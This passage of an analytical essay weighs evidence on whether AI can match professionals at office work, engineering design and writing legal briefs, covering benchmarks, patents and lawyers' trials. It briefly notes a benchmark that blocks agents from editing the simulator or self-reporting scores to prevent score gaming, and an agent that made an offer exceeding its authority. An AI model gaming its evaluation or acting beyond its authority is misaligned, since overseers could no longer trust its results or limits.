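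The evidence so far favours the whole-job view, but Barres and colleagues also put 54 professionals in the agent's role. Working alone, the professionals passed 39.6% of the checks and completed only 6.2% of their workdays without a failure. The conditions were hard, since the company was new to them and the clock ran eight times faster than real time. On the tasks where the comparison was possible, the average agent scored 26 percentage points higher than the professionals on technical checks and 21 points higher on organizational checks other than discretion, even though some of the professionals had an AI assistant. The two scored about the same on discretion.

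Work is therefore not safe from AI just because it involves other people. The result might reverse if the test allowed more time, and that is well worth testing.

Other simulated workdays already look easier for the best models. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes nine-hour days in 56 invented companies, each with 15 simulated colleagues and a handbook of 29 documents. An agent passes only if it meets every responsibility and does nothing forbidden. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of the days, while 13 of the 18 models passed fewer than 20%. These differences are so large that it makes little sense to discuss what AI can do in an office without naming the model.

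### Skill, access and permission

Critics of the whole-job view reply that an AI can fail at a whole job for reasons other than a lack of skill. No AI has a licence to practise law, so it would fail any test that required it to sign and file a brief, even if judges thought the brief was superb. A firm may also refuse to give an AI access to its email, or a client may not want to confide in one.

Access has already affected a score on the Remote Labor Index. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), reported that US export controls interrupted the first evaluation of Fable 5 after 218 of the 240 projects. It scored 16.1% on the projects it attempted. If the 22 projects it never received had counted as failures, the score would have been 14.6%. The difference was small here, but in a real workplace, missing passwords and permissions could account for most of an AI's apparent failures.

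The reply is strongest against evidence from the labour market. If law firms still employ as many associates as before, AI may lack the skill, but the reason could equally be insurance, regulation or habit. The reply is much weaker against staged tests. Ng gives the human and the AI the same computer and the same access, and nobody files anything with a court, so any difference in results should mostly reflect skill.

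Some failures that involve trust are still failures of skill. Astra had full access to the advertiser's contract and could have learned from it that the offer needed approval, but it made the offer anyway. Knowing the limits of one's authority, keeping a secret and asking the client the right question are all skills. It would be a mistake for critics of the whole-job view to excuse failures at these as matters of permission, or for its defenders to count the missing licence as a lack of ability.

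A test about briefs could therefore leave the signature to a licensed lawyer and keep the rest of the job. The tester could withhold a few important facts, let the subject question a client who knows them, and return the first draft with a partner's comments. These steps would add a few hours of a lawyer's time per brief, far less than three days, and would catch an AI that writes a well-argued brief but has misunderstood the client's problem.

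## The view that the product must work: inventing a device

A brief has to persuade somebody, so any test of briefs depends at some point on a reader's opinion. Opinions matter less for a device, which may work even if experts doubt it. In 1927 Harold Black, an American telephone engineer, invented the negative-feedback amplifier, which returns part of its output to its input to reduce distortion. The idea so contradicted what electrical engineers believed that Black waited more than nine years for his US patent. The British Patent Office treated his application like one for a perpetual-motion machine, although AT&T had 70 of the amplifiers working in a telephone building in Morristown, New Jersey.

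On this view, a tester should give an AI a problem statement, have somebody build what it designs, and measure the result. If the problem calls for a latch that holds 600 newtons, the tester pulls on the latch with 600 newtons. The result doesn't depend on how good the drawing looks or whether a grader likes long answers. A human baseline is also easy to get, because an engineer can work from the same statement and have the design tested the same way. The Marcus–Brundage bet can't settle the matter because it excludes physical tasks.

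Sarathy and Scheutz (2017), in *The MacGyver Test*, came close to proposing such a test for robots. They named it after a television hero who escapes from danger with paper clips and rubber bands. The tester gives the robot a goal that it can't reach with what it knows, but could reach if it discovered something new about its surroundings or its own abilities. In their example, a robot has to tighten a screw without a screwdriver. It has a towel, a coin, a mug and some duct tape nearby, and has to work out that the coin will turn the screw, then use the coin to tighten it.

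Whether a problem qualifies therefore depends on what the particular robot knows. Sarathy and Scheutz prove that an agent can determine this in principle, but that the computation is intractable in general. Choosing a problem is even harder with today's language models, because they have almost certainly read about people using coins as screwdrivers. Another limitation is that the test measures improvisation, while good engineers often plan so that nobody has to improvise.

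### One latch, four hurdles

"AI has invented a device" can mean that it produced a design on paper, that the design passed a simulation, that somebody built the object and it worked, or that the working object was also new. A hypothetical example shows how much these claims differ. The task is to invent a latch for a storeroom door. The latch must hold against a pull of 600 newtons, about the weight of a 61-kilogram person, and someone must be able to release it under that load with one hand, using a push of no more than 20 newtons.

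On paper, the AI proposes a steel bolt that slides into the door frame, with a lever to draw it back. It assumes that friction will be a fifth of the load, so moving the bolt would take 0.2 × 600 = 120 newtons. A lever that multiplies the user's push by eight would reduce this to 15 newtons, well within the limit.

In simulation, an engineer's software divides the parts into thousands of small pieces and calculates the stress in each. It shows the lever bending near its pivot, so the AI thickens the lever, and the revised design passes. The simulation still uses the AI's assumption about friction, because nobody has supplied another figure.

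A technician builds the latch in the workshop and finds that the bolt is rougher than expected. Friction is 35% of the load, or 210 newtons, so the user has to push with about 26 newtons and the latch fails. The AI can ask for a smoother bolt or a longer lever. A lever that multiplies the push by 12 reduces the force needed to 17.5 newtons, and the latch passes.

To count as an invention, the latch must also differ from everything that already exists. A search of old patents then finds a farm-gate latch with the same bolt and long lever. So the AI hasn't invented a latch, though it has designed one that works, as a competent engineer might have done.

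Simulation is stronger evidence in some fields than in others. The logic of a digital circuit behaves almost exactly as its model predicts, which is why companies spend large sums manufacturing chips they have tested only in simulation. Friction, wear and loose fits are much harder to predict, so a simulation of a latch is less reliable than one of an adding circuit.

### Koza's definition of machine invention

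The computer scientist John Koza tried to define machine invention long before language models could design anything. His method, genetic programming, breeds computer programs or designs. It starts with a population of mostly poor candidates, keeps the ones that score best, and combines and mutates them to make the next generation. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, counted at least 76 results that he considered competitive with human work, including circuits, antennas and optical lenses. A result qualifies if it meets any one of eight criteria, slightly shortened here:

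- Somebody patented it in the past, or it improves on a patented invention or would qualify for a patent today.
- It equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal published as new.
- It equals or beats a result in an archive kept by an internationally recognised panel of experts.
- It is publishable as a new scientific result, regardless of the fact that a machine created it.
- It equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem on which people have made repeated progress.
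- It equals or beats a result that its field considered an achievement at the time of its discovery.
- It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty in its field.
- It wins or holds its own in a regulated competition against people or programs written by people.

*Definition of “Human-Competitive”* refers readers to two books by Koza and his colleagues, from 1999 and 2003, for a detailed discussion of the criteria. They were a serious attempt to stop AI researchers from congratulating themselves for solving toy problems, but some are fairly easy to meet. Koza's 76 results include a football-playing program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs at the 1998 RoboCup contest, and a filter circuit that George Campbell had patented in 1917.

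Counting the filter is defensible because the Patent Office had already decided that Campbell's circuit was new and not obvious in his day. If a program reaches the same circuit without having seen it, a tester can rely on that decision instead of seeking a new opinion. Koza adds that most of the results that matched the function of a patented invention did so in a new way that would not infringe the patent.

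The same argument is much weaker for a language model. Genetic programming began with more or less random combinations of parts and had no patents to draw on. A language model was probably trained on Campbell's patent, or on a textbook that explains it. If the model produces his filter, it may only have memorized the design.

Koza's best evidence is a patent for something that had not existed before. It concerns controllers, which keep a system at a chosen setting, as cruise control does with a car's speed. The usual kind, which two British engineers patented in 1939, adds three responses: to the current error, to the error accumulated so far, and to how fast the error is changing. Engineers have to decide how strong each response should be, and for decades they used standard tuning rules. Karl Åström and Tore Hägglund published better rules in 1995.

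Genetic programming then evolved rules that did better still. The patent by Keane, Koza and Streeter, *Apparatus for improved general-purpose PID and non-PID controllers*, sets the strength of the response to the current error at

0.72 × *K* × e^(−1.6/*K* + 1.2/*K*²) − 0.001234000198 × *T* − 0.000006117274273

*K* is the smallest amplification that makes the system oscillate, and *T* is the time one oscillation takes. A human engineer would be unlikely to write constants to ten significant figures. The patent compares the evolved controllers with Åström and Hägglund's on the 16 systems those two had used, along with others, so Koza's team had not simply chosen easy test cases. It also covers three controllers whose parts are arranged differently from the usual design.

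These systems were mathematical models of industrial equipment, so the controllers had passed tests only in simulation. An examiner also accepted that they were new, but neither result shows how they would have performed in a factory. Google Patents lists the patent as expired for fee-related reasons, so its owner apparently did not think it was worth paying to keep.

### Tests that stop at simulation

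Most current engineering benchmarks also rely on simulation, because it is cheap and gives every model the same conditions. *Toward Engineering AGI*, by Guo, Li and colleagues, describes EngDesign, a benchmark of 101 design tasks in nine fields. Graduate students and researchers wrote the tasks, and professors in each field reviewed them. The AI might have to design a controller that keeps a stirred tank at the right temperature. There are infinitely many correct answers, so a program runs each design in a simulator and checks it against the requirements. Every task comes with a reference design that passes, which shows that the task is possible.

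The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34.4% of its attempts, with three attempts at each task. It passed 63% of its robotics attempts, but every model scored zero on the five analog circuit tasks. Only 20 of the 101 tasks concern mechanical systems or structures, the fields closest to the latch, and o3 passed 24% of its attempts in mechanical systems and 31% in structures. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI can design now.

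EngDesign also measured consistency, which matters to anyone paying for a prototype. The most consistent model, o1, passed all three times on 62% of the tasks it passed at least once. That would be too inconsistent for a professional engineer. However, the models had to submit their designs without access to the simulator, which could have helped them discard bad ones.

*Frontier-Eng* (2026), from Navers Lab, gives an AI agent 47 tasks, each starting with a design that already works. The agent tries to improve the design by proposing a change, seeing the simulated result and trying again until its budget runs out. In one task, it has to charge a battery as fast as possible without overheating it or shortening its life too much. The agent can't edit the simulator or report its own score, because it might then raise its score without improving the design.

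OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the most robust of eight models, but the benchmark was hard for all of them. Improvements became rarer in proportion to the number of attempts, and each tended to be smaller than the last. Suppose the chance of an improvement is 1 on the first attempt, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on. An agent would then average about 5.2 improvements in 100 attempts and 7.5 in 1,000. If the second improvement is half the size of the first, the third is a third of the size and so on, the extra 900 attempts raise the total gain by roughly 15%. More computing helps, but an agent that started with the wrong kind of design may run out of money before it finds a better one.

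*Frontier-Eng* argues that engineering creates most of its value through this sort of refinement. That is quite plausible, and a professional who could reliably make trusses 15% lighter would have plenty of work. But refinement falls short of inventing a device, because someone else has already supplied one that works.

Beautiful Machines, a specialist partner, made the hardware-design tasks for GDPx, the multi-field benchmark from SemiAnalysis. At the launch in November 2026, Kan and colleagues ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first in both hardware design and chip design. A ranking of models doesn't show how any of them would compare with an engineer. Newer models overtook Opus 5.5 overall later that month and may also have changed the order in hardware.

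Nvidia and ChipAgents, a startup that helps customers automate chip design, have a separate test for that work. According to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*, the best agent, which ran on Claude Fable 5.1, scored only 16.6% in October 2026. ChipAgents deliberately made the test difficult, so the score means little without a chip engineer's score to compare it with.

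### Objects that somebody built

A small contest in October 2023 came unusually close to the test this view calls for. Six teams of two had 48 hours in a university workshop to build a free-standing device that would fire a foam dart as far as possible. Each team had about $30, whatever it could scavenge, and access to 3D printers and laser cutters. Five teams were made up of fifth-year mechanical engineering students. The sixth took all its instructions from ChatGPT, mostly the GPT-4 version, and its two members had promised to contribute no ideas of their own. The students didn't know that one team was following ChatGPT's instructions.

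At the end, each team fired one new dart once, and the organisers measured the distance. ChatGPT's team came second. It was good at generating concepts, but it abandoned some promising ones after minor setbacks and overcomplicated its designs.

This result is impressive for a 2023 model, but it is weak evidence about how AI compares with professionals. The opponents were students, and there was only one ChatGPT team, with one attempt. If all six teams had been equally good, each would have had a one-in-three chance of coming first or second. The two people building for ChatGPT had also finished their master's degrees, so they were slightly more experienced than the students they competed against. Still, nobody could dispute how far the dart went, and repeating the contest with a current model and working engineers would cost very little.

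AI has now contributed to some much more expensive products. In June 2026 OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, and said that OpenAI's own models had sped up its development. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) benchmarked the finished chip at OpenAI's laboratories, at the company's invitation, and report in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test on several leading open models. Jalapeño therefore meets the standard that the product must work.

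It is harder to say how much of the chip AI designed. OpenAI gives nine months from design to production, while Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from hiring the first team members to sending the design to the manufacturer. Human engineers were evidently in charge throughout. In November, OpenAI said that its models had optimised circuits used in the chip. A benchmark of the whole chip can't separate the effect of those optimisations from that of the engineers' work. To measure it, somebody would have to compare the same circuits with and without the AI's changes.

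A startup has made a bolder claim for a processor called Frostbite. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that it delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional processor. The advantage fell to 3.83 times on the 15 workloads that AI had not tuned, which is still large and probably the fairer figure. AI did far more of the design than it seems to have done for Jalapeño, but these tests took place before manufacture, and a finished chip could change some figures, including power consumption.

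In biology, a robot can sometimes build what an AI designs. R&D World reports that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, designed and ran more than 36,000 protein-synthesis experiments in six months and cut the cost of synthesis by 40% compared with the previous benchmark. The result is a recipe, not a device, but it passed a physical test, which a persuasive explanation could not have influenced. AI agents at Stanford designed 92 nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and two of them bound better to recent variants of the virus that causes Covid-19. Two good candidates can justify making and testing all 92 when each is cheap, but hardly anyone could afford to do this if each cost as much as a chip.

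### What patent law adds

Patent offices have decided for centuries whether something is an invention. American law requires an invention to be useful, new and not obvious to "a person having ordinary skill in the art", meaning an ordinary practitioner in the field. An invention is not new if a single earlier document or product already has all its features. To judge obviousness, an examiner can combine several earlier sources and ask whether an ordinary practitioner would have thought of combining them.

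The storeroom latch fails on novelty because the farm-gate latch already has every feature. If the search had instead found a sliding bolt with a short lever and an oven door with a long one, the latch would be new. An examiner would probably still reject it, since lengthening a lever to reduce the force is the first thing most engineers would try.

A patent is weaker evidence that the device works. Examiners generally decide from written documents and rarely ask to see the device. They mostly rely on the applicant's account, and Black's experience with British examiners shows that they can also be wrong when they doubt it. A patent and a load test therefore provide evidence of different things, and a tester who wants to know whether an AI has invented a working device needs both.

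The novelty requirement, though, seems too strict for comparing AI with a skilled professional. The law defines an invention as something that would not have been obvious to an ordinary practitioner. Many excellent engineers spend whole careers designing brackets, pumps and latches that work, meet the budget and contain nothing patentable. An AI that did the same would match them. A test that demands a patentable device compares AI with inventors, who are a much smaller group.

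Novelty may also become less impressive as AI makes new designs easier to generate. De Rassenfosse (2026), in *Patents after the Invention Machine*, argues that the important change is the falling cost of generating candidate inventions, and that patents could end up rewarding ideas that would have appeared anyway. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 latch designs, of which ten are both workable and patentable. If it can't identify those ten, an engineer has to find them among the other 9,990. A good test would therefore let the AI submit only one or two designs.

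### Inventing something and being named as the inventor

The best-known legal cases about AI inventors have little bearing on this. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Thaler says his AI system, DABUS, conceived two inventions by itself: a food container with a fractal surface, and a flashing light for attracting attention in an emergency. In 2019 he applied for US patents with DABUS as the sole inventor. The US patent office refused the applications because it regards conception as a mental act, which requires a mind. R&D World lists similar refusals from the European Patent Office and authorities in six countries or territories, including Britain, Australia and South Korea.

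These refusals were about who can be named as the inventor on the form, not whether the container keeps food warm or the light is easy to spot. South Africa granted a patent, but without substantive examination, so its decision is no better evidence that DABUS invented anything. Germany's Federal Patent Court accepted a compromise that names Thaler as the inventor and mentions that he prompted DABUS. Thaler objects to this too, because he says nobody prompts DABUS.

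Koza's team avoided the problem by naming three men as the inventors on the patent, although genetic programming had evolved the controllers. Companies that use AI in research now usually do the same. The number of patents that name an AI would therefore stay close to zero however inventive AI became, and patents that name people don't show how much those people contributed.

### Where opinion comes back in

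A load test gives a definite result, but someone has to decide what to load and how. The repaired latch meets its specification, yet the person it was meant for may not be able to open the door. If the bolt has to move one centimetre, a lever that multiplies force by 12 has to move 12 centimetres at the user's end. An experienced designer would have asked who the user was, because that movement is easy for someone who can push with an arm but impossible for someone who can only squeeze with a hand.

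Writing the problem statement is a substantial part of the work. EngDesign's descriptions average about 780 tokens, or very roughly 600 words, so an expert has already turned a vague need into targets that a program can check. An inventor often begins with only an annoyance, or might have noticed that a storeroom would be better with a different door. A test that starts from a complete specification measures engineering design, which is worth measuring, but it doesn't measure the ability to find the problem.

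Judging novelty also requires opinion, because a search can't prove that an idea is new. In the Ginkgo project, GPT-5 proposed the most important change of ingredient before it had access to the internet or to the paper that set the previous benchmark. Yet Michael Jewett, who heads the laboratory behind that paper, called the final recipe "broadly similar" to his own. GPT-5 may have reached the idea independently, or parts of it may have been in the older literature it had learned from. The recipe saves 40% either way, but people can reasonably disagree about how inventive it was.

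The builder has the most room to influence the result without anyone noticing. ChatGPT's helpers promised not to contribute ideas, but they had to tell it whether each prototype had worked and why it had failed. Working out why is often the hardest part of engineering. A technician testing the storeroom latch who writes "the bolt sticks because the guide is rough", instead of just recording a measurement such as "26 newtons", has already solved the problem. Even a technician who follows the rules may straighten a crooked spring out of habit.

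A stricter contest could give everyone the same technician, who builds exactly what the instructions specify, reports only measurements and photographs, and records every question. But if the human engineers also have to work through the technician, they can't pick up the latch and feel where it catches, which is how many of them find faults. If they build the device themselves, they have the advantage of being able to handle it, which the AI can't do. Using the technician for everyone compares skill at design, while letting the engineers build compares what a client would actually get, so the organisers would do well to run both.

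## Whether AI already writes briefs at a professional standard

Most of the evidence on AI and legal writing comes from people who used AI as an assistant. It can show that AI is useful to them, but it is much weaker evidence about what AI could write by itself. A lawyer who edits an AI's draft can hide a fault in its argument, just as a technician who straightens a spring out of habit can hide a fault in an AI's design.

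Much of the evidence also concerns work related to briefs, such as legal memos and oral argument. A legal memo tells a colleague or client how the law applies to a problem, including the weak points in the client's position. At oral argument, appeal judges question lawyers about the briefs they have filed. Writing a memo takes much the same research as writing a brief, but the memo's reader wants a candid answer, while a judge reading a brief also hears from the other side.

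### Law students with an AI assistant

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, has helped run three randomised trials of AI in legal work. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, and graded the results blind. Students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but their work was only slightly and inconsistently better. Where GPT-4 improved the work, the weakest students gained the most.

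In the next trial, 127 students from Michigan and Minnesota did six tasks that the researchers developed with working lawyers, such as drafting a contract and analysing a complaint, the document that begins a lawsuit. According to Michigan Law (2025), each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a tool that draws on legal sources for its answers. About 42 students therefore did each task in each condition.

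LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI* (2025) reports that two AI tools, o1-preview and Vincent AI, substantially improved the quality of work on four of six tasks. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) also found productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five of the tasks. At the top of that range, a student could do in one hour what would otherwise take two hours and 18 minutes. The tools did especially well on complex work, including persuasive letters, which are probably the closest of the six tasks to writing a brief. o1-preview added depth to the analysis, and Vincent AI did not increase the number of hallucinations.

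Both tools date from 2024, so these results are out of date. In April 2026 Schwarcz published a follow-up study with Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland and Allan Erbsen. About 100 second- and third-year students took part. *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, published by Midwest Frontier AI and written by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the study, describes the design. The AI was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the legal problem concerned servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions that stay with an object when it changes hands.

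Students first had up to 75 minutes to write a memo from five supplied sources, setting out the rule and its exceptions. One group used Gemini and the other did not. Everyone then answered six multiple-choice questions without AI or the sources. Next, they had up to an hour, again without AI, to write a memo applying the rule to a client's facts. This memo had to recommend arguments for the client and rebut counterarguments, so it was the task closest to planning a brief. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise this second memo with Gemini.

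The students who used Gemini for the first memo finished it sooner, and Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* puts the improvement in their work at 50% to 70%. They also wrote better second memos, although nobody used AI for those. This surprised the researchers, who had predicted that early use of AI would weaken students' understanding. In Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, Schwarcz credits AI with giving the students a better grasp of the legal framework. Part of the gain may simply have come from the first memos, which students could consult while writing the second and which were better in the Gemini group.

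The revisions went less well. Weak drafts often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. Some of this pattern would probably appear even if the revisions made no difference, because students with unusually high scores have often been a little lucky with the problem or the grader and tend to score lower the next time. Everyone revised with AI, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the change was luck. The pattern therefore doesn't establish that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote better than the weakest law students and worse than the best.

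The order of work may matter too. Kahn (2025), in *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?*, describes a study in which doctors did best when ChatGPT made the first diagnosis and they gave the second opinion, and worse when the order was reversed. The kind of help also matters. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) cites an experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

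All three of Schwarcz's trials compare students who had AI with students who didn't, so they don't show whether the work reached a professional standard or how a memo written by Gemini alone would have scored. If the unaided students averaged 40 marks out of 100, a 60% improvement would bring those with AI to 64, and a partner might still send their memos back. The gain in quality grew over time, from slight with GPT-4 to large with Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the tasks also changed between the trials.

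### Research and exam papers by AI alone

Lawyers and AI have been compared directly on legal research, which is one part of writing a brief. Kahn reports a 2025 study by the testing company Vals AI that scored research answers for accuracy, authoritativeness and appropriateness. The lawyers, who could use digital search tools, had a median score of 69%. ChatGPT scored 74%, and the specialised legal tools Midpage, Alexi and Counsel Stack scored 76%, 77% and 78%.

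Critics complained that the study left out Harvey and other well-known products. The omission matters to a law firm choosing software, but it hardly weakens the comparison with lawyers, because all four AI tools tested beat them. Unlike in the LegalBenchmarks.ai study of contracts, the result doesn't depend on picking the best tool. ChatGPT was the most accurate of the four on many types of question, but it lost points on authoritativeness. This would be a bigger handicap in a brief than in a research answer, because a court needs to know which authorities it must follow.

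*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), a study of Indian legal exams, found that the best models matched or beat past human pass marks on multiple-choice papers, but no model matched a top human candidate in long written answers. The models made procedural mistakes, handled authorities imprecisely and did not follow the structure a particular court expects. But a top candidate is far above the average lawyer, so a model could fall well short of that standard and still write as well as most people who passed.

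*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gives stronger evidence that AI fell short. It reports that the official committee that examines candidates for Poland's National Board of Appeal marked exam papers written by AI and found numerous legal and logical weaknesses. This committee decides which human candidates are good enough, so it was applying a real professional standard. The models tested are now more than a year old, though, and legal AI has improved a good deal since.

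### What OpenAI published with Astra for Law

In September 2026 OpenAI launched Astra for Law, a product for legal research and drafting. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*, explains that OpenAI built it by adding two things to the existing GPT-6 Astra model: instructions for legal analysis, and a search index of more than 230 million web addresses covering American case law, statutes, regulations and court rules.

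OpenAI tested Astra for Law on 200 questions from the private part of Vals AI's Legal Research Bench. Working alone, it passed the overall correctness check on 54%, compared with 38.7% for GPT-6 Astra with ordinary web search. On questions about case law, Astra for Law found 24% more of the reference cases. In a separate test, it retrieved up to 54% more of the target passages from the correct opinions.

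Because the model is the same, the improvement must come from the index and the instructions. So at least some of what looks like poor legal reasoning in a general chatbot is probably a failure to find the right source, which is easier to fix.

Astra for Law still failed 92 of the 200 questions. Its 54% score isn't comparable with the 74% ChatGPT scored a year earlier, because the two tests used different questions and marking. The 54% also has no human baseline, so it doesn't show how Astra for Law compares with lawyers.

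These are also the seller's own results, on a benchmark the seller chose. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) claims improvements on "end-to-end legal workflows" as well, meaning legal work from start to finish. Artificial Analysis provides some independent support. On its version of Harvey's benchmark, Astra for Law 6.2 scored higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, but only by about seven tasks out of 120.

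A week after the launch, OpenAI published a customer's account of drafting with the model, *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Harvey says the model substantially improved document formatting and produced better-structured work. Both companies benefit from the praise, and better formatting would do little to improve a brief.

### Claude argues a Supreme Court case

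The appeals lawyer Adam Unikowsky tested AI on a harder task, oral argument. He has argued fifteen cases in the US Supreme Court, according to his firm, Jenner & Block. One was *Williams v. Reed*, about whether a state can make people go through its own administrative process before they sue over their federal civil rights. In July 2025, nine months after the hearing, he gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs, the key precedents and a few tips on oral advocacy, then had it answer the questions the justices had asked him. He turned the answers into speech with a synthetic voice and spliced them into the Court's recording.

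In *Automating oral argument*, Unikowsky concludes that "a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate". He found all of Claude's answers clear and responsive, and several contained clever arguments he had not thought of. Claude missed the point of a few questions, but he notes that human lawyers sometimes do too.

Unikowsky also asked Claude for three ways in which the Twenty-First Amendment, which ended Prohibition, supported his side. Claude was reluctant because the amendment has nothing to do with the case. When he insisted, it gave three arguments. One was that the amendment gives states special power over alcohol, which shows that the Constitution draws clear boundaries between state and federal authority. Unikowsky doubts he could have done better with six hours to prepare.

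This is one expert's verdict, and he knew which answers were Claude's. He also tidied the transcript and left out a couple of questions that made no sense after Claude's answers. Lawfare's *An AI Playground for the Courts* (2026) notes that the audio needed substantial editing. The real hearing took place months before Anthropic released the model, so Claude's training data may have included the transcript, with Unikowsky's own answers. In his favour, he published both versions so that anyone could compare them, and few lawyers have much to gain by saying that AI can do their job.

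For briefs, a more serious limitation is that Claude began with finished ones. Lawyers had already chosen the arguments and found the authorities, and Claude only had to explain and defend them. Unikowsky himself says hallucinations matter less at oral argument because advocates aren't supposed to bring up cases from outside the briefs, but someone writing a brief has to find those cases. Much of Claude's advantage was also speed, which matters less in writing a brief than at oral argument, where an advocate has two or three seconds to begin an answer.

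The Prohibition answers show why skill at oral argument might not carry over completely to writing briefs. The Twenty-First Amendment doesn't belong in a brief for this case. Claude's first reaction, that the amendment was irrelevant, showed better legal judgment than the three arguments it then made.

In an earlier experiment, Unikowsky asked Claude to analyse the Supreme Court's divided opinions on the Confrontation Clause, which gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Justice Elena Kagan, who had written some of those opinions, told a judicial conference in July 2025 that Claude had done "an exceptional job". She is the kind of reader a brief has to persuade, but she was praising an analysis of existing opinions, and she knew that an AI had produced it.

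### What practising lawyers report

Chris Kercher, a litigator at the American law firm Quinn Emanuel, told Kahn that "Claude Opus 3 writes better than most of my associates". Associates at the firm used to spend days researching and writing memos, which senior lawyers drew on for their briefs. Now AI writes the first drafts, and the associates edit them and check the facts and citations, so lawyers have worked on anything that reaches a court.

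Kercher's opinion carries some weight because his firm has reorganised its work around it. But he founded the firm's data and analytics group, so he is probably more enthusiastic about AI than the average partner, and he knew which drafts came from AI. He praised the writing as clear and organised, but he thinks it still takes experience to tell whether an argument is sound and whether it will work before a particular judge. Opus 3 came out in 2024, so if he was right about it, current models should compare even better with his associates.

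He thinks the most experienced lawyers often get the most out of AI, but in Schwarcz's first trial the weakest students gained the most. Both could be true, because a weak student with limited time gains from almost any competent draft. A senior lawyer doesn't need help writing a competent memo, but can quickly tell which of the AI's ideas are worth keeping.

Lucas Hale, a junior associate at McDermott Will & Schulte, gave a reporter a much less favourable account at around the same time. He was happy to use AI for routine chores, but when he asked ChatGPT complex legal questions, it hallucinated, rambled or failed to answer. He said that answering a very narrow question or a question of first impression is "the kind of thinking that the tool can't do".

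If Hale is right, AI fails at the kind of novel case that forecasters care about. But he was describing a general chatbot, and the results for Astra for Law suggest that a proper legal index would fix some of the problems he saw. A novel question may also need less invention than it seems. In the delivery-robot case, the company's arguments combine the purpose of the park rule, recent statutes from elsewhere and a 1931 decision. All of these are in print, and the skill lies in finding and combining them.

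The little direct evidence on unsettled law also goes against Hale's view. In the law professor study, the AI's advantage was no smaller on questions where the law was vague or conflicting, and Claude was not outmatched on a question hard enough to reach the Supreme Court. But the AI wrote short answers in both cases, so neither result shows that it could build a long argument on a point no court has decided. Hale could still be partly right.

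Neal Katyal, who argued the 2025 tariffs case *Learning Resources v. Trump* in the Supreme Court, used AI to rehearse. *Facts & Fictions* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) examines his account of Harvey, a system he had trained on 25 years of the justices' questions. Katyal says it "predicted the contours of the very argument I would face". An experienced colleague could probably have predicted much of the argument too, so a fair test would count the questions that the AI predicted and his colleagues missed.

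*AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) applies stricter tests to AI systems that play the justices in rehearsals. It checks whether their questions cover the important issues and expose flaws in the lawyer's logic, and whether the systems are too agreeable. The tests revealed limitations that would have been hard to spot with simpler methods. A brief-writer could use such a system to find the weak points in a draft, but the AI would again be helping a lawyer.

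### How much of the brief criterion this supports

The bet asks for briefs that are cogent, persuasive and free of hallucinated cases. The evidence is strongest for cogency. Models from 2025 could already organise difficult legal material well enough to improve on law students' memos and to satisfy a Supreme Court specialist. It would be surprising if the best models of December 2026 could not write a cogent brief from a complete file.

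There is less evidence that AI briefs are persuasive. Students and AI wrote the persuasive letters in Schwarcz's second trial together, and Unikowsky and Kercher both knew whether AI had written what they were reading. None of these studies had judges or appeals lawyers compare whole briefs blind, which would provide stronger evidence. The best current models can probably write a brief that many lawyers would find persuasive if somebody supplies the record and the main authorities. It is much less certain that they can choose the right arguments unaided.

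The evidence is weakest for the bet's requirement that a brief contain no invented cases. Vincent AI added no hallucinations to the students' work, but matching a law student doesn't guarantee a brief with none. Claude invented nothing in *Williams v. Reed*, but it didn't need to look beyond the documents it was given. At Quinn Emanuel, associates check the citations. If the panel accepts a brief that a lawyer has checked in this way, AI can very likely meet the criterion already. An AI working alone would have to find its own authorities and catch any false ones before the brief is filed.

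## How accurate citations must be

An invented case is the only citation error that the Marcus–Brundage bet explicitly rules out, but there are others. The table shows five kinds of error that the company's lawyers could make in the delivery-robot appeal. The cases are fictional except for *McBoyle v. United States*, the 1931 decision about a stolen airplane.

| Error | What the company's brief does | What would catch it |
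|---|---|---|
| Fabricated case | Cites *Parcel Robotics v. City of Dayton*, an Ohio decision that does not exist | Looking up the reference |
| Fabricated quotation | Attributes to *McBoyle* the words "no machine without a driver is a vehicle", which are not in the opinion | Searching the text of the opinion |
| Misgrounded citation | Cites *McBoyle* for a rule that a vehicle must carry passengers | Reading the opinion |
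| Overruled authority | Relies on a 1962 decision that a motorised golf trolley is not a vehicle, which the state's highest court rejected in 1990 | Checking how later courts treated the decision |
| Omitted adverse authority | Leaves out a ruling by the state's highest court that a motorised wheelbarrow is a vehicle under a similar ordinance | Researching the question again |

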